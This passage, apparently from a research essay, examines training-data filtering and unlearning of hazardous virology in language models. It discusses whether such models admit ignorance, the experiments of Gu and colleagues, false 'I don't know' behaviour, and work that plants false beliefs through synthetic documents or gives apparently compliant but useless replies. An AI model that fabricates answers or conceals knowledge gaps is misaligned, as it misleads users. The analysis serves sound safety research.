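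Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, offers a more general defence. He argues that people are prone to bias but overestimate their own reasoning, so each of us can see why others should take advice but not why we should. If he is right, waiting for people to ask for help won't work. According to Bullock, Ahlstrom-Vij defines a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims at least partly to make them epistemically better off.

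An interference can fit this definition and still be unjustified, so Ahlstrom-Vij adds two conditions that together are enough to justify it. The first, according to Jackson's *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology*, is that the person interfering has good reason to believe it will leave at least one person epistemically better off and nobody worse off. The second, which Bullock describes and Ahlstrom-Vij calls the alignment condition, is that any moral or practical reasons also favour the interference, or at least do not count against it. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that controls the media and schools so completely that it can remove all misleading information. Its citizens might have more accurate beliefs, but we would still have strong reasons to fear a government with so much control.

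A biosecurity filter doesn't meet the requirement that nobody ends up epistemically worse off, because the student learns less about influenza than she otherwise would. Ahlstrom-Vij presents his conditions as sufficient, so failing one doesn't prove that filtering is wrong, but the developer needs a different defence. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* points to a further difficulty. Evidence about one question often bears on others, so someone who withholds it may change beliefs they never meant to affect. The paper concludes that a justified paternalist needs an unusually strong epistemic position, which most would-be paternalists are unlikely to have, and which a developer lacks if it can't tell which answers its filter changed.

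Even if these arguments justified the filter, they might not justify hiding it. Judges don't hide the rules of evidence from jurors. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Ruling on Objections*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western United States, has the judge explain that rules control what the jury can receive in evidence. When the judge upholds an objection to a question, jurors must ignore the question and "must not guess what the answer would have been." Jurors therefore know that they are getting a selection. Jackson suggests that people who agree to serve on a jury may consent to this selection, in which case it might not be paternalism. A developer could similarly state that it had removed some virology and that users shouldn't draw conclusions from the missing material.

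The jury example gives less support to notices on individual answers. Judges often exclude evidence before a trial begins, and the jurors never learn that it existed. They know only that the rules apply, much as a user would know from a general notice that a filter applies. But the lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge excluded and can challenge the decision on appeal. If a developer conceals its filter, people outside the company will find it difficult to object that it removed too much.

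Some interferences work only if nobody reveals them. Bullock's example is placebos, which she says work only when the patient has a false belief about the treatment. A filter, however, works whether or not users know about it, because a model that never learned some piece of virology can't explain it to anyone. Concealing the filter therefore needs its own justification, and the attention hazard is the best candidate.

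People may also object to the secrecy itself. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to a sleeping man, so that he learns quantum mechanics without noticing. She thinks he could rightly complain about the secret interference even if he had wanted to learn the subject. In her view, competent adults have a claim to decide whether others interfere with them, and that claim always counts somewhat against paternalism. She therefore rejects the alignment condition as too strict and prefers to weigh an interference's benefits against its drawbacks.

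### Protecting other people

Filtering for biosecurity is arguably not paternalism. The developer wants to protect people whom an attacker might infect, and doesn't expect the student to become better informed. One could stretch the concept to include this. Pritchard counts the jury rules as epistemic paternalism even though he notes that they mainly benefit defendants. Bullock allows for an indirect form, in which someone interferes with one person's inquiry to benefit others. For example, a tutor might falsely warn a student about a surprise exam so that she revises and can help her classmates. But the courts hope that jurors will reach more accurate verdicts and the tutor hopes that the classmates will learn more, whereas a biosecurity filter is meant to prevent deaths.

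The objection that adults should decide for themselves applies to choices that mainly affect the person making them, and the spread of knowledge about pandemic viruses could affect everyone. The developer can therefore justify the filter without claiming to know what is good for the user. But public safety justifies only as much secrecy as it requires. Airports, for example, tell passengers that they screen luggage but don't reveal what the scanners miss.

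Pritchard asks whether a person would have consented to an interference if she had been consulted, knew the relevant facts and was fully rational. The student might well accept a filter that made an outbreak less likely. It is harder to see why she would agree not to be told about the filter, unless telling her would also help an attacker.

One argument for silence really is paternalistic. A developer might worry that a notice that virology had been removed would lead people to distrust everything the model tells them about vaccines, and might keep quiet to prevent that mistake. The developer would then be acting for the users' own epistemic good, so Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions would apply directly. They would be difficult to meet, because silence leaves some users worse off, including the student who would have gone to the library if she had known. The developer might do better to name the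 removed subject and add that the model's knowledge of vaccines is unaffected. But the developer couldn't be sure this was true with a filter as broad as the one O'Brien and colleagues built, and some extra caution about the model's answers on vaccines might be reasonable.

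## Whether models with removed knowledge admit that they do not know

If a filtered model told the student that it didn't know whether avian influenza could spread between mammals, she would at least have a reason to look elsewhere. The gap does more harm when the model answers as though nothing were missing. The most direct measurements of whether models admit ignorance come from small unlearned models, which almost never did so unless researchers had trained them to. The main tests of filtered models gave them no opportunity to say that they didn't know.

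### Why models guess

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models invent answers. Newer models may do better on such questions, but the explanation applies to language models in general.

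Part of the problem begins in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts it has learned. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of observations that appear only once in a sample; the two are roughly equal. Building on this, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

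Their more general result compares producing an answer with judging one. Take a list of statements, half of them true statements from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can sort this list if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The proof shows that

share of wrong answers ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

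A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction in brackets is tiny. If the model has never seen the date, it may be no better than a coin toss at judging whether an answer is valid. The share misjudged is then close to a half, and the share of wrong answers is close to one unless δ is large.

The last term, δ, is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training text. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, but its δ would be large because it would imitate the training text badly. Pretraining trains the model to imitate that text well, so it tends to keep δ small.

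Developers can change this after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer could easily build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to the rest. They think models keep guessing largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission might still score lower than a passable answer that contained falsehoods.

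For example, a filtered model might take a test of 100 questions with four options each. It can answer 60 of them without guessing. The other 40 are about the removed subject, so it can only guess, and on average it gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Marks for a wrong answer | Total if it guesses | Total if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| −1 | 40 | 60 |
| −3 | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual marking in the top row, guessing earns ten extra points, so a developer that trains its model to score well on such tests teaches it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The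 bottom two rows of the table correspond to required confidences of 50% and 75%.

Tests of unlearning can have a similar flaw. Researchers who use WMDP-Bio want an unlearned model's accuracy to fall to about 25%, the score for random guessing, but a model that confidently picks wrong answers can also reach that score. *Distinguishable Deletion* uses a more informative test, in which another language model grades written replies. Its marking guide rewards clear refusals and penalises made-up information. However, its separate correctness scale gives the highest marks to replies that are "completely wrong or opposite of truth", so a fabricated reply would lose marks on one scale and gain them on another.

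### How a filter might encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests that filtering would make it harder for a model's confidence to match its accuracy. This is an extrapolation, since they don't discuss the removal of hazardous subjects.

Their proofs assume that the questions people ask resemble the training text. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. Filtering makes it fail for the removed subject, because users still ask about that subject after the developer deletes it from the training text.

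Suppose that 5% of users' questions are about the removed subject, and that the model gets 10% of all other questions wrong. If it gets every question about the removed subject wrong, its overall error rate is 14.5% (95% × 10% + 5%). That is 45% more errors than at a 10% error rate, and all the extra errors are about the removed subject. A developer that checked the model's confidence only against questions drawn from the text left after filtering would measure the 10% error rate and miss the extra errors.

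The filter may also delete text that could teach a model caution. Papers on an unsettled question often include statements that nobody yet knows the answer, and a model trained on many of them may learn to respond the same way. A filter that removes whole documents removes these statements along with the findings. The training data will still include a lot about birds, farms and seasonal flu, so the model has plenty of material for a plausible answer about how avian influenza spreads.

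However, a model might easily recognise that a question full of unfamiliar terms is outside its knowledge. Rathi and Radford succeeded in teaching models to decline medical questions, which offers some support, though only for filters that remove individual words and phrases. Web search could also fill the gap before the model had to guess. But Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

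### How often unlearned models admit ignorance

Gu and colleagues tested whether models respond that they do not know when asked about knowledge that unlearning has removed. They tested nine existing methods from all three families of unlearning. Most of their results come from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested fewer methods on a second model with 8 billion parameters, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in some places and Qwen3-8B in another.

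Under one definition, a reply about forgotten material is dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the material, makes something up in its place, or admits uncertainty but drops the admission when asked again. The definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require an intent to deceive.

To measure how often each model admits that it doesn't know, the researchers asked it about 1,200 WMDP-Bio questions without answer options. The rejection rate is the percentage of questions that the model refuses to answer or says it is uncertain about. A simple program identifies these replies by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer". After each rejection, the researchers asked the model whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and told it to answer yes or no. The rejection rate after this second question counts only the rejections where the model then said yes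 or refused again, still as a percentage of all the original questions.

The table gives the main results, apparently all for Zephyr-7B. The methods RMU and BLUR scramble representations, and ReVa is a further stage of training that Gu and colleagues invented. The last column is the second rate divided by the first.

| Model | Rejection rate | After a second question | Rejections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
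| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

The original model had little reason to reject most of these questions, since it got 64.7% of the multiple-choice versions right. RMU removed much of that knowledge, yet the model still answered nearly every question. We can't tell whether RMU made rejections slightly rarer, because the program that counts them isn't accurate enough. When Gu and colleagues checked it against another language model's judgement on 4,000 replies, the program wrongly flagged 2.3% of ordinary answers as rejections. That error rate is higher than the measured rejection rate for either the original model or the RMU model, so the true rates could be close to zero.

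RMU's procedure helps to explain this. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to work out what to write. The developer picks a layer and a random direction *u*, which is also a list of numbers, and scales it by a constant *c*. Training then lowers

forget loss = average of ‖activation − *c* × *u*‖²

over all the tokens in the forget set. The double bars stand for distance, so the loss is small when text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to the same meaningless point. The usual retain loss protects everything else. When someone asks about the forgotten subject, the later layers receive little usable information about it. But nothing in this procedure teaches the model to say so, and its earlier training still leads it to write a fluent answer.

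Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it could seriously damage the heart. After unlearning with RMU, the model produced a fabricated description of the drug, and after a method that lowers the probability of correct answers, it produced repeated meaningless symbols. A patient would recognise the symbols as a fault, but might believe the description. Gu and colleagues present Vioxx as knowledge that a developer ought to remove, which seems a strange choice, because a patient would need to know the drug's dangers.

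The example shows that fabrication happens, but not how often. The rejection rate doesn't separate the other replies, which could be correct, incomplete, false or gibberish. An RMU model that answers almost every question after losing most of the relevant knowledge is presumably often wrong, but the researchers didn't count how many of its replies would have fooled a reader.

### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

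Training the unlearned RMU model on examples in which it declines to answer raised its rejection rate to 63.41%, but the model abandoned more than half of those rejections when asked whether it was sure. Gu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly links certain phrases in the question to a stock reply, without giving the model a stable way to recognise what it does not know.

ReVa tries to alter the model's internal state instead. It starts with a model that has already gone through RMU and works as follows:

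1. The researchers write 20 questions that the model can't possibly answer. One asks how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith, born in Springfield, Illinois, in 1990. They add strict instructions to admit uncertainty.
2. They record the model's activations at the point where it has finished reading each question and is about to reply. Averaging these over the 20 questions gives a direction *r* for each layer, which represents the state of being about to say "I don't know".
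3. They train the model on the forget set again with a loss like RMU's, but with *r* in place of the random direction *u*. Layer 18 of 32 worked best. A retain loss on Wikipedia text protects the model's other knowledge.

Text about the removed subject should now put the model into roughly the same state as an impossible question does. The results were better than with "I don't know" training, especially for BLUR with ReVa, which kept 98% of its rejections. Even so, that model failed to reject more than a third of the original questions.

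The two-question test is also short. In a longer test with ReVa, the researchers rephrased each question over five rounds, and the rejection rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. People often rephrase a question when they don't get an answer, so a persistent student might eventually get an answer from a model that has little knowledge to base it on.

ReVa required little computation for a model of this size, taking about six minutes on two graphics processors. It also didn't make the model reject everything. The model answered 1,592 questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 1,591 for the original. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles harmless questions close to the removed subject, such as how a vaccine works. A model that declined all of those questions would be honest about its limits but of little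 use to a biology student.

A rejection isn't always an admission of ignorance. The examples in the "I don't know" training paired questions with replies such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." A user who reads this will probably think the model has the information and is following a rule against sharing it, which would be wrong if RMU had removed the information. ReVa's examples all expressed a lack of knowledge, so its rejections are probably closer to admissions of ignorance. The follow-up question may also make the models look less consistent than they are, because a bare "No" counts as giving up the rejection even if the model never invents an answer.

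### False admissions

Some models that appeared to admit ignorance were doing something else. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. With NPO, a method that lowers the probability of correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter model chose E on 71.01% of questions, which would be strong evidence of honesty if taken alone.

The researchers then replaced E's text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California," and kept it in the same position. The model chose it on 71.12% of questions. It had evidently learned to avoid options A to D, or to prefer the last position, regardless of E's text. When the researchers put the extra option in a random position, the NPO model chose "I don't know" on 19.24% of questions and the weather sentence on 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

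This happens because NPO and similar methods reward the model for making the right answer less likely, without setting a point at which it is unlikely enough. The model can always improve its training score by shifting more probability to other words, however irrelevant. This does so much damage that NPO cut Zephyr-7B's correct answers on the general knowledge test from 1,591 to 53.

In the random-position test, the original model chose "I don't know" on 9.87% of questions and the weather sentence on 3.69%, so it seldom admitted ignorance but did respond to what the option meant. The RMU model chose them on 18.32% and 15.51% of questions, so most of its apparent admissions were probably guesses. ReVa did little to improve this. With the extra option fixed at E, the RMU model with ReVa chose "I don't know" on fewer than one question in ten, although it had rejected about 60% of the open questions,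 so how often it admitted ignorance depended heavily on the question format.

A model can also deny having knowledge that it still has. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on "I don't know" replies without first scrambling anything. Its rejection rate rose from 5.92% to 15.01%, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 71.09% to 70.70%, so its "I don't know" was often false. The student might not mind, since the reply would still send her to the library, but a developer that cared about safety should, because someone could still get the knowledge by asking in a different way.

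### What filtered models have shown so far

None of the models in these experiments had gone through data filtering. RMU disrupts a model's processing of a subject it has already learned, whereas filtering leaves the processing intact but keeps the relevant documents out of training. A filtered model might therefore write more coherent guesses, or it might detect unfamiliar terms more reliably. The results from unlearned models are a reason to worry about filtered ones, but we can't use them to estimate how often a filtered chatbot would admit a gap.

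The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built can't show whether models with removed knowledge admit that they do not know, because they had no conversational training and were evaluated only on set tests. Even when the options are hidden from the model, its score depends on which of four answers it assigns the highest probability, so it cannot abstain. A chance-level score shows that the model lacks the knowledge, but not whether it would say "I don't know" or make something up in conversation.

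Rathi and Radford came closer to testing whether filtered models admit that they do not know. They trained filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters to chat, then asked them common medical questions from the public. Another language model graded each reply for relevance, coherence and correctness. When the filter had removed individual medical words and phrases, replies were about four times less relevant and coherent than those of the unfiltered model, and ten times less correct. Removing whole documents had a milder effect. Performance on instructions unrelated to medicine barely changed.

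These scores confirm that filtering can worsen a model's free-form answers on one subject without worsening its answers on others. But none of the three criteria measures whether a model admits ignorance. A reply of "I don't know" would be relevant and coherent but would presumably score low on correctness, so we can't work out from the average scores how many such replies there were. The sharp fall in relevance and coherence suggests that plain admissions were not the usual response.

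Some evidence points the other way. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did not remove a subject from the training text, but used a program to replace the names of people, places and other things with labels such as "PERSON184". The resulting models had almost no memory for facts about particular people or places. The researchers compared them with models of the same size trained on the original text.

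Cohen and colleagues then asked both kinds of model to answer questions using Wikipedia passages found by a search program. The passages didn't always contain the answer. On the NQ question set, the models trained without names abstained 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary models, and they also scored higher, at 44.9% compared with 35.7%. Two other question sets showed the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues also report that the confidence of the models trained without names matched their accuracy better. Removing knowledge from the training text therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to guess.

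However, their set-up differs from a biosecurity filter in a way that probably matters. They replaced the names in users' questions too, then put the real names back into the answers, so the questions looked like the models' training text. The student's question about influenza would not, because the filter changes the training text but not her question. The models also had the evidence in front of them and had to judge whether it was good enough, which is easier than noticing that something is missing from memory. The experiment is better evidence about a filtered chatbot that searches the web than about one that answers unaided.

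All these models are also much smaller than those behind popular chatbots and have had far less conversational training. Larger models may be better at recognising the limits of their knowledge, or better at producing a convincing guess. A more informative experiment would give the same conversational training to a large filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, ask both open questions about the removed subject, and count how often each admits it does not know, makes something up, or gives a true answer that omits well-known research. The last category would be the hardest to count, because someone who knows the research would have to read the replies.

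### Replacing the removed knowledge with falsehoods

A developer could go further and teach the model false information about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this as a safeguard, reasoning that a model with false beliefs about dangerous biology might be harder to retrain than one with none. They took the idea from a 2025 post by Anthropic's alignment team on changing a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, which another model writes. They describe that work as a successful proof of concept.

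The team had a language model rewrite the WMDP-Bio forget set in two ways. The weak version introduced errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The strong version changed the text drastically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. The team then mixed the rewritten documents into the final stage of training.

O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing evidence that adding false documents worked better than filtering alone. Models trained on the false documents were perhaps slightly slower to relearn the real material, at least on the multiple-choice test, but the documents often raised the models' scores on tests of the knowledge they were meant to suppress. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about biology, even false text, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests. They also think that rewriting documents one at a time produced unrelated errors,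 which were unlikely to give a model a coherent set of false beliefs.

In a separate experiment on small chat models, the researchers used synthetic training to make the models answer harmful requests with responses that appeared to comply but were useless. This didn't protect the models well against attempts to get around their safeguards either. These failures don't prove that the approach can't work, and the researchers say future attempts may need more carefully designed documents.

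If someone did get it to work, it would mislead many ordinary users, because a model can't reliably tell a student from an attacker whose time a developer might hope to waste with false instructions. The weak version's errors were meant to escape the notice of people without expertise, including most students. An expert attacker might spot the mistakes and look elsewhere, while a student believed them.

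Gu and colleagues reject a related unlearning method, by Eldan and Russinovich, that replaces forgotten facts with plausible false ones. They argue that an invented answer misleads users more than an open statement of uncertainty. The developer would also be more clearly to blame for it than for an ordinary gap. A developer that filters out virology can say that it only withheld information, as a library does when it doesn't buy a book, and never intended any particular wrong answer. It can't say this if it trained the model on false virology, because it then chose to have the model teach falsehoods.

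## Whether users take a model's silence to mean that nothing is known

The harm from an undisclosed gap depends partly on how the reader interprets it. The student who asked about avian influenza might decide that nobody has studied how the virus could spread between mammals. She might instead suspect that the answer is incomplete, look elsewhere, and lose a few minutes. Or she might never wonder what the answer left out. Experiments on missing information, most of them without language models, suggest that this last reaction is common.

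### Silence as evidence

Logic textbooks list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, typically with an example such as "ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't." But scientists often use arguments of the same form. If a large trial of a drug turns up no serious side effects, that is a good reason to think the drug is fairly safe. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) treats both arguments as matters of probability. On this account, the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and other arguments of the same form are legitimate. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir report experimental evidence for this view.

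The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the silence would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if true ÷ chance of silence if false)

Suppose the student thinks a certain finding about influenza is equally likely to exist or not. If it exists, she expects a capable model to leave it out 10% of the time. If it doesn't, she expects the model to say nothing of it 95% of the time and to invent it the other 5%. Across 200 questions like hers, half of them about findings that exist, she would expect the model to be silent on 10 real findings and 95 imaginary ones. Only 10 of those 105 silences involve a real finding, so after a silence she should put the chance that the finding exists at about 9.5%.

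Now suppose the developer has filtered the subject, so that the model is silent on 90 of the 100 real findings. Of the 185 silences, 90 then conceal a real finding, so the right answer is about 48.6% and she learns almost nothing from the silence. If she doesn't know about the filter, she will still arrive at 9.5%, because she is reasoning correctly from the wrong figure for how often the model is silent on real findings.

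Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not the teapot was there, so seeing nothing is no evidence against it. A thorough filter makes research nearly as undetectable to a student using the model, but she believes the model would show her the research if it existed.

A very weak model would also be silent about most real findings. If it missed 70% of them, the right answer after a silence would be about 42%, close to the figure for the filtered model. But a user can tell from the weak model's other answers that it is weak and lower her expectations, while a filtered model's other answers don't show her that anything is missing.

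She may also know that developers sometimes filter, but not whether this one did. The table shows what she should conclude, depending on how likely she thinks the developer is to have filtered this subject.

| Chance that the subject is filtered | Expected silence about a real finding | Chance that the finding exists, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 30% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 34.5% |
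| 100% | 90% | 48.6% |

The middle rows are the best estimates she can make with what she knows, but they are poor estimates for any particular subject. At 25%, she is too trusting about subjects that the developer filtered and too suspicious about those it did not filter.

Checking with a second model can make a user's estimate less accurate. If she treats the two models' silence as independent evidence and knows of no filtering by either developer, her estimate of the chance that something is known drops from 9.5% to about 1%. If both developers filtered the subject, the correct estimate is still about 47%.

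How a user interprets a model's silence depends on what information she expects it to have. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives the usual condition for a sound argument from ignorance, which is that we would know the claim to be true if it were, though it also argues that some sound arguments of this kind don't need it. Goldberg's requirement that a source have good coverage is a practical version of this condition. In the calculation, meeting the condition would make the chance of silence about a real finding zero, so silence would prove that the finding doesn't exist. No chatbot is that reliable, but a user who has rarely noticed one fail might treat it as though it were.

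### Forgetting what is out of sight

The student in the calculation notices the silence and works out what it means. Many people don't do this, even with money at stake. Enke (2020) tested this in *What You See Is All There Is* with a guessing game at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. If someone had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number over 100 and included lower ones only when needed to reach a minimum of three.

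Participants knew this rule, and Enke required them to answer questions about it correctly before starting. In one round they saw 150, then 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. But anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and so were probably around 70 each, which brings the best estimate down to 110. The 74 people who played this version answered 119 on average. A control group of 38, who saw the same four numbers and a 70 in place of each hidden one, answered just under 110 on average.

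Enke scores each answer on a scale where 0 means the person allowed for the hidden numbers correctly and 1 means they ignored them. Over eight rounds, the two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6 on average, depending on the statistical method. That average is a little misleading, because few people consistently made a partial correction. Enke could identify a stable strategy for about half of the participants in this and two similar versions of the game. Of these, 87% either allowed for the hidden numbers exactly or ignored them completely.

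Enke's follow-up tests suggest that difficult arithmetic isn't the main reason people ignored the hidden numbers. When he asked participants directly for the average of a set of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% got it right. People also ignored the hidden numbers when the computer had picked them at random, which left no bias to correct for. And when the visible numbers were harder to add up, people neglected the hidden ones more, although those were just as easy to work out. Enke concludes that for many participants the hidden numbers never came to mind. A one-line hint on the screen to pay attention to the numbers not shown helped most, reducing the median score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30.

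The guessing game is very different from a question about bird flu, but in some respects it should have been easier. Participants knew that the computer was hiding numbers, which numbers it tended to hide and how many were missing, whereas the user of a model with an undisclosed gap knows none of this. The result about awkward sums is also worrying for science questions, because a reader working to follow a dense paragraph on viral proteins has less attention for what the paragraph leaves out.

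Enke's game also poses a problem for the proposal that developers give notice. His participants were rather like users who have read a model card that names the removed subject, and many of them still answered as though nothing were missing. Their answers improved when they received a hint at the moment of decision.

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people who, unlike Enke's players, did not know that something was hidden. They asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, with no indication that anything had been left out.

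Readers of the one-sided articles rated their information as no less adequate than the control group did, felt just as competent to decide, and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). In the control group, 55% favoured merging. That share was about 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against.

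Half of the people in the one-sided groups then read a second article with the missing arguments. About two thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that their support for merger was about the same as the control group's. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would be harder to change. The result is mildly encouraging for a student using a filtered model, because a later lecture or textbook could largely correct the effect of what the model left out. But she would have to come across one, and someone who feels well informed has little reason to look for it.

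These readers seem to have realised in a general way that there was more to learn, but this did not lower their opinion of what they had read. When asked whether they still had questions about important details, they placed themselves around the middle of the scale, as did the control group. They were also fairly curious to read a second article. Gehlbach and colleagues did not ask whether arguments on the other side existed, and some readers might have said "probably" if asked. In describing the student's mistake, we should therefore distinguish thinking that an answer is good enough from thinking that nobody has done the research, though either could stop her from looking further.

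### When somebody has a reason to keep quiet

People might be more suspicious when they know that the source chooses what to reveal. Economists have long argued that they should be. If a restaurant doesn't display its hygiene rating, customers can assume that the rating is poor. A restaurant with a middling rating then does better to display it than to be taken for one of the worst. By the same reasoning, nearly every restaurant ends up disclosing its rating, and customers should not be misled by those that don't.

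Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game to test how people interpret silence. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver had to guess it if the sender stayed silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and the senders who withheld information predicted this accurately on average. Receivers were most over-trusting when they got no repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out.

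Chatbot users may not get the feedback they need to notice what a model leaves out. Someone given a wrong recipe sees that the cake doesn't rise, but a student whose model omits a line of research has no occasion to learn that she trusted it too much. Even feedback may not be enough. Enke gave one group six practice rounds, with the true answer after each pair, and they still neglected the hidden numbers afterwards as much as anyone else. His feedback showed people that they had been wrong but not why, and six rounds may be too few.

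Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where players learned from the results of other people's investments. They also found that this neglect was more harmful when the other players were more sophisticated.

None of these games reproduces the motive behind a biosecurity filter. A restaurant hides a bad rating to attract customers, and a customer who thinks about it can guess that the rating is bad. A developer that filters out virology isn't trying to make users believe anything about influenza. Even a very suspicious user who asked herself what the company would gain by misleading her about bird flu would probably conclude that it would gain nothing, and trust the model's answer.

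### Readers of chatbot answers

Researchers studying people who use language models have mostly tested whether those people can tell when an answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 participants. Participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions came from MMLU, the exam-style test that O'Brien and colleagues used to check their filtered models, and were hard enough that most participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. Others were general trivia. The researchers included both questions on which the models' confidence was high and questions on which it was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

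Participants overestimated how often the models were right. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when these were no more accurate. A filtered model can still write at length about birds and seasonal flu, and the student would trust its answer more because of the length.

Steyvers and colleagues also tried a remedy. A language model assigns a probability to the answer it chooses, which can serve as a measure of its confidence, but users don't normally see it. The researchers had the models open their explanations with wording that suggested low, medium or high confidence. When that wording matched the probability, participants' estimates moved closer to the model's confidence and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people respond to expressions of doubt, which could help when a filtered model would otherwise make something up, provided its internal confidence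 is low when it does so.

The remedy wouldn't help with an answer that is true but incomplete. "Avian influenza circulates mainly among wild birds and poultry" is correct, and a filtered model could rightly assign it a high probability. If the wording matched that probability, the answer would sound confident, but the research on mammals would still be missing. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence that a statement is correct, which is different from confidence that it leaves out nothing important. The models they studied, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also old. People may overestimate today's models less, because these are much more accurate and leave less room for overestimation.

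The format of a chatbot's answer probably makes omissions harder to see. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) contrasts search engines, which return a set of documents for the reader to compare, with language models, which combine everything into a single answer. If the student had typed her question into a search engine, she might have seen a headline about the controversy even without opening the article. She could not come across it this way in a chatbot's single answer. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it applies less to chatbots that search the web and list their sources, as long as the user looks at the list.

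The nearest thing to a field test is a laboratory trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The two groups had similar overall success rates. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND published a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave incorrect advice.

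They examined one planning decision that had a correct answer and that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who reached it as having chosen correctly, but according to the notebooks, 31 of the 60 began their last attempt with a choice that could not have worked.

This doesn't quite prove that novices can't recognise bad advice, because the count shows only what people did, and someone can act on advice she doubts if she has nothing better. Some may also have made the wrong choice without any help from a model. Still, these people had weeks to work on the task and a strong interest in getting it right, and about half of those who reached the decision had it wrong at the end. If mistakes with practical consequences can last that long, users are unlikely to discover omissions with no consequences on their own.

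Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Better models help users, but they also make an undisclosed gap more misleading. If the student comes to expect a model to miss only 2% of real findings instead of 10%, a silence will lower her estimate from 50% to about 2%. On a filtered subject, the correct estimate would still be about 48.6%.

### Omissions that a reader can see

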